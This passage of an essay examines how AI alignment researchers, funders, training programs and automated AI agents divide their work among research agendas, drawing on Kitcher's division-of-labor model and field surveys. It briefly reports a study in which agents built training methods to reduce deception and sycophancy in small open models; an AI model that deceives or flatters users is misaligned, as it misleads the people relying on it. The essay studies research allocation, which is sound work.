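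The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. People choosing their own next project would think for longer and might agree more. But all ten researchers came from one fellowship program and one research center, and a wider sample might agree less.

Disagreement makes it harder for researchers to find and fill gaps, but it can keep those who choose the approach they think is most likely to work from crowding together. Suppose each of Kitcher's chemists independently picks the method she thinks is more likely to work, and most, but not all, favor method 1. How often two chemists agree then determines how the field divides between the methods.

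| How often two chemists agree | On method 1 | On method 2 | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100 | 0 | 0.497 |
| 77 percent | 87 | 13 | 0.637 |
| 68 percent | 80 | 20 | 0.680 |
| 53 percent | 62 | 38 | 0.733 |

If chemists agreed as rarely as Baig's researchers did at first, they would unintentionally spread out slightly better than credit-seekers. If alignment researchers disagreed that much about whole approaches and followed their own judgment, they should be less concentrated than Arb's figures suggest. Perhaps they agree more about approaches than about proposals. They may also copy one another, or work on what an employer, funder or mentor chooses for them.

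### Who decides in practice

Company hiring explains much of the concentration of alignment researchers on one approach. According to Arb Research, the 500 or more people in iterative alignment work mainly in post-training teams, which adjust a model after its main training. A company needs such a team to sell a usable product, whether or not anyone there worries about AI safety. Few of those people would volunteer to move to a theoretical agenda, so their number is weak evidence of how mission-motivated researchers choose what to work on.

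A company can also deliberately spread its researchers across different approaches, because it gains no matter which team succeeds. Arb lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, with subjects ranging from interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to the welfare of the models. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind study interpretability too, so companies with varied approaches may still duplicate one another's work. Managers don't always decide what researchers work on, either. Arb quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on."

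Companies can quickly drop an approach they decide isn't working. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, the tool that two groups had applied to language models in 2023, and gave its work on them lower priority. The rest of the field was still working on them. Arb's review for that year lists 44 works on sparse coding, more than for any other agenda except attacks on current models, and lists the agenda's funders as "everyone, roughly."

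Outside the companies, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has unusual influence. It is listed as a funder of more than twenty agendas in the review, and it also paid for the review. It has offered $40 million for technical AI safety research across 21 areas. In its call for work on evaluating AI capabilities, it said it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. Anyone could apply, including people who wanted to found a new organization.

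A call like that can fill a gap, but a funder can be wrong about where the gap is, and when it supports so many agendas, its mistakes affect much of the field. Arb already counted more than a hundred people working on capability evaluations. Open Philanthropy funded more because it thought the existing evaluations weren't good enough for what people expected of them, which is a reason to think the work is important rather than neglected.

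A funder who pays ten people to work on a neglected approach has the same effect as ten researchers who choose it because it is neglected. The grant is valuable if everyone else works on the most promising approach. If everyone else competes for credit, the funded researchers may only replace people who would have worked on the neglected approach anyway.

Government money reaches some of the smallest agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda has three researchers and four funders. Two of the funders are British public bodies, UK AISI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the others are Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Arb doesn't report how much each gives, but with four funders, the agenda seems more likely to be limited by a shortage of people who know the mathematics than by a shortage of funding. If so, a program that trained people would help more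 than another call for proposals.

Training programs leave much of the choice of topic to mentors. MATS, the fellowship that led the most papers in the conference count, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. With so few fellows per mentor, the topics fellows work on largely depend on which mentors the program accepts.

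Baig and colleagues wrote the questions in TASTE with the help of 93 projects that full-time researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. These mentors worked at Anthropic, UK AISI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their projects fell into three areas: control, model organisms and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves).

Control and model organisms had only a handful of papers each at the main machine learning conferences, so these mentors were sending newcomers to topics where few people were earning conference credit. This is some evidence that mission motivation can draw people to work that brings few of the usual rewards. But fellows choosing from that list would not learn about most of Arb's 70 agendas. Each project also had to suit one or two people with four months and $15,000 a month for computing, which rules out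 approaches that need a critical mass of researchers or years of preparation.

### The drift toward easy problems

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a forum post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, that most of the field had drifted toward problems that are easy to make progress on and away from the ones that matter most. He compared it to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, people who attempt the hardest problems usually have few results to show, while those who choose easier ones produce results that attract newcomers and money.

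This could happen even if nobody abandoned a hard problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field of a hundred researchers starts with half on a hard problem and half on an easy one, and grows by 20 percent a year, roughly the rate *Methodology* gives for AI safety. Someone on the easy problem produces ten times as many visible results as someone on the hard one, and newcomers split between the problems in proportion to the results they see from each. The hard problem gains people every year, but its share of the field falls from 50 percent to 23 percent after five years and 11 percent after ten.

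The newcomers in this example might care only about the mission. Like best-bet researchers, they would take visible progress as evidence that an approach is promising, and both groups would be wrong whenever progress is a poor guide to importance. O'Connor's labs change a field in a similar way, because labs that earn more credit leave more successors.

Wentworth has a stake in the argument because he works on natural abstractions, one of the agendas that Arb estimates has ten people or fewer. Researchers on the larger agendas can also reply that he is wrong about which problems matter. Arb summarizes the case for iterative alignment as a long list of assumptions, including that progress will be fairly smooth and that making AI systems capable is harder than making them aligned. Someone who accepts those assumptions doesn't think the crowded agendas avoid the real problem. Arb also lists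 criticisms of the assumptions, including an argument that alignment "remains a hard, unsolved problem."

Another reply is that researchers on easier problems find out sooner when they are wrong. Google DeepMind's team could test sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, see that the method did badly, and turn to other work. A theorist whose ideas don't yet apply to any working system may work for years without learning whether they are any good. Easier problems may also prepare people for harder ones, although the short projects in training programs leave little time to move on.

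The drift may also be smaller than it looks, because Arb's review probably undercounts people working on problems too unclear to write a paper about.

These replies make it less certain that the present division is bad, but newcomers who follow visible results will still favor tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter. A field could reach a good division that way only by luck. A gap-filler might avoid this by asking how much the hard problem would gain from one more person, but she would have to trust her own estimate when the people working on it have few results to show her.

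### AI agents as researchers

AI agents don't need credit, and the people who run them can assign them to any approach. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that developed training methods to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth).

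Five agents worked on each problem at the same time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score on a set of public tests. It posted the result to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranked every method so far. The agents could copy and extend one another's code. They continued for up to 48 hours or until their scores stopped improving.

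For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose their own methods, which covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The comparison favors the agents because they could learn from each score and their best method was the highest-scoring of about 150, while the researchers never saw how their ideas scored.

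Chen and colleagues also looked at how varied the agents' ideas were. Variety declined only slightly during the runs, while scores kept rising. That doesn't show what more variety would have done. In a better test, five agents started from five different human ideas, and they did no better than agents that chose their own directions. In two further runs, agents could try only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning methods were much more novel than in the earlier runs, and sometimes scored better.

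Kitcher's problem is much milder in this setting. His chemists each commit to one method and wait to see whether it works. An agent that gets a score after half an hour can try one approach, drop it and try another, so a few agents can cover many approaches even if they all begin with the most promising one. Fast scores are available only for problems with good tests, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems because they had such tests. Much of alignment theory has no quick test, so agents working on those questions would still have to divide up the approaches in advance.

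Agents also make neglected approaches less risky to try because they are cheap. Five agents running for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the computing power for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so one idea that took eight hours cost $1,200.

AI agents also crowd together when left to choose for themselves. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) gave a thousand AI agents running the same model the titles and abstracts of the 114 research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent chose which articles to read in full. The agents were split into ten groups of a hundred. In five groups, they chose one after another and saw how many earlier agents had picked each article. Agents in the other five groups saw nothing about anyone else's choices.

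Agents who couldn't see earlier choices picked 17 articles each on average, and a hundred of them covered 74.8 of the 114 articles. About 39 went unread because copies of one model choose similarly, like the chemists who all weigh the same evidence the same way. Groups that could see earlier choices covered 53.4, leaving about 21 more unread. Those agents picked fewer articles each, but their choices were still more concentrated when Chupilkin compared equal numbers of selections.

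A second experiment showed that popularity itself attracted agents. Chupilkin took 20 articles of middling appeal and started a random half of them with five selections each. Agents picked an article 60 percent of the time if it had this head start and 14 percent of the time if it didn't.

Credit-seekers in the simulations spread out better when they saw more of their colleagues, but Chupilkin's agents bunched up when they saw what others had chosen. The difference is that Chupilkin's agents, unlike credit-seekers, lost nothing by joining a crowd. The experiment concerned reading lists in economics, where little is wasted if two agents read the same paper, so agents choosing research projects might behave differently. But it suggests a risk in publishing headcounts like Arb's. A researcher who wants to fill gaps can use them to see where she is needed, but a newcomer looking for the most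 promising approach may read them as recommendations.

Whoever runs the agents can avoid this by hiding the counts or by giving each agent a different part of the problem. Kitcher imagined a philosopher-monarch with complete control over the scientific workforce and an "unerring eye" for the merits of theories. A company with thousands of agents may come close to that control, but it still has to judge how to divide the agents among approaches. When Baig and colleagues tested AI models on their 92 pairs of proposals, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the experts 60 percent of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance.
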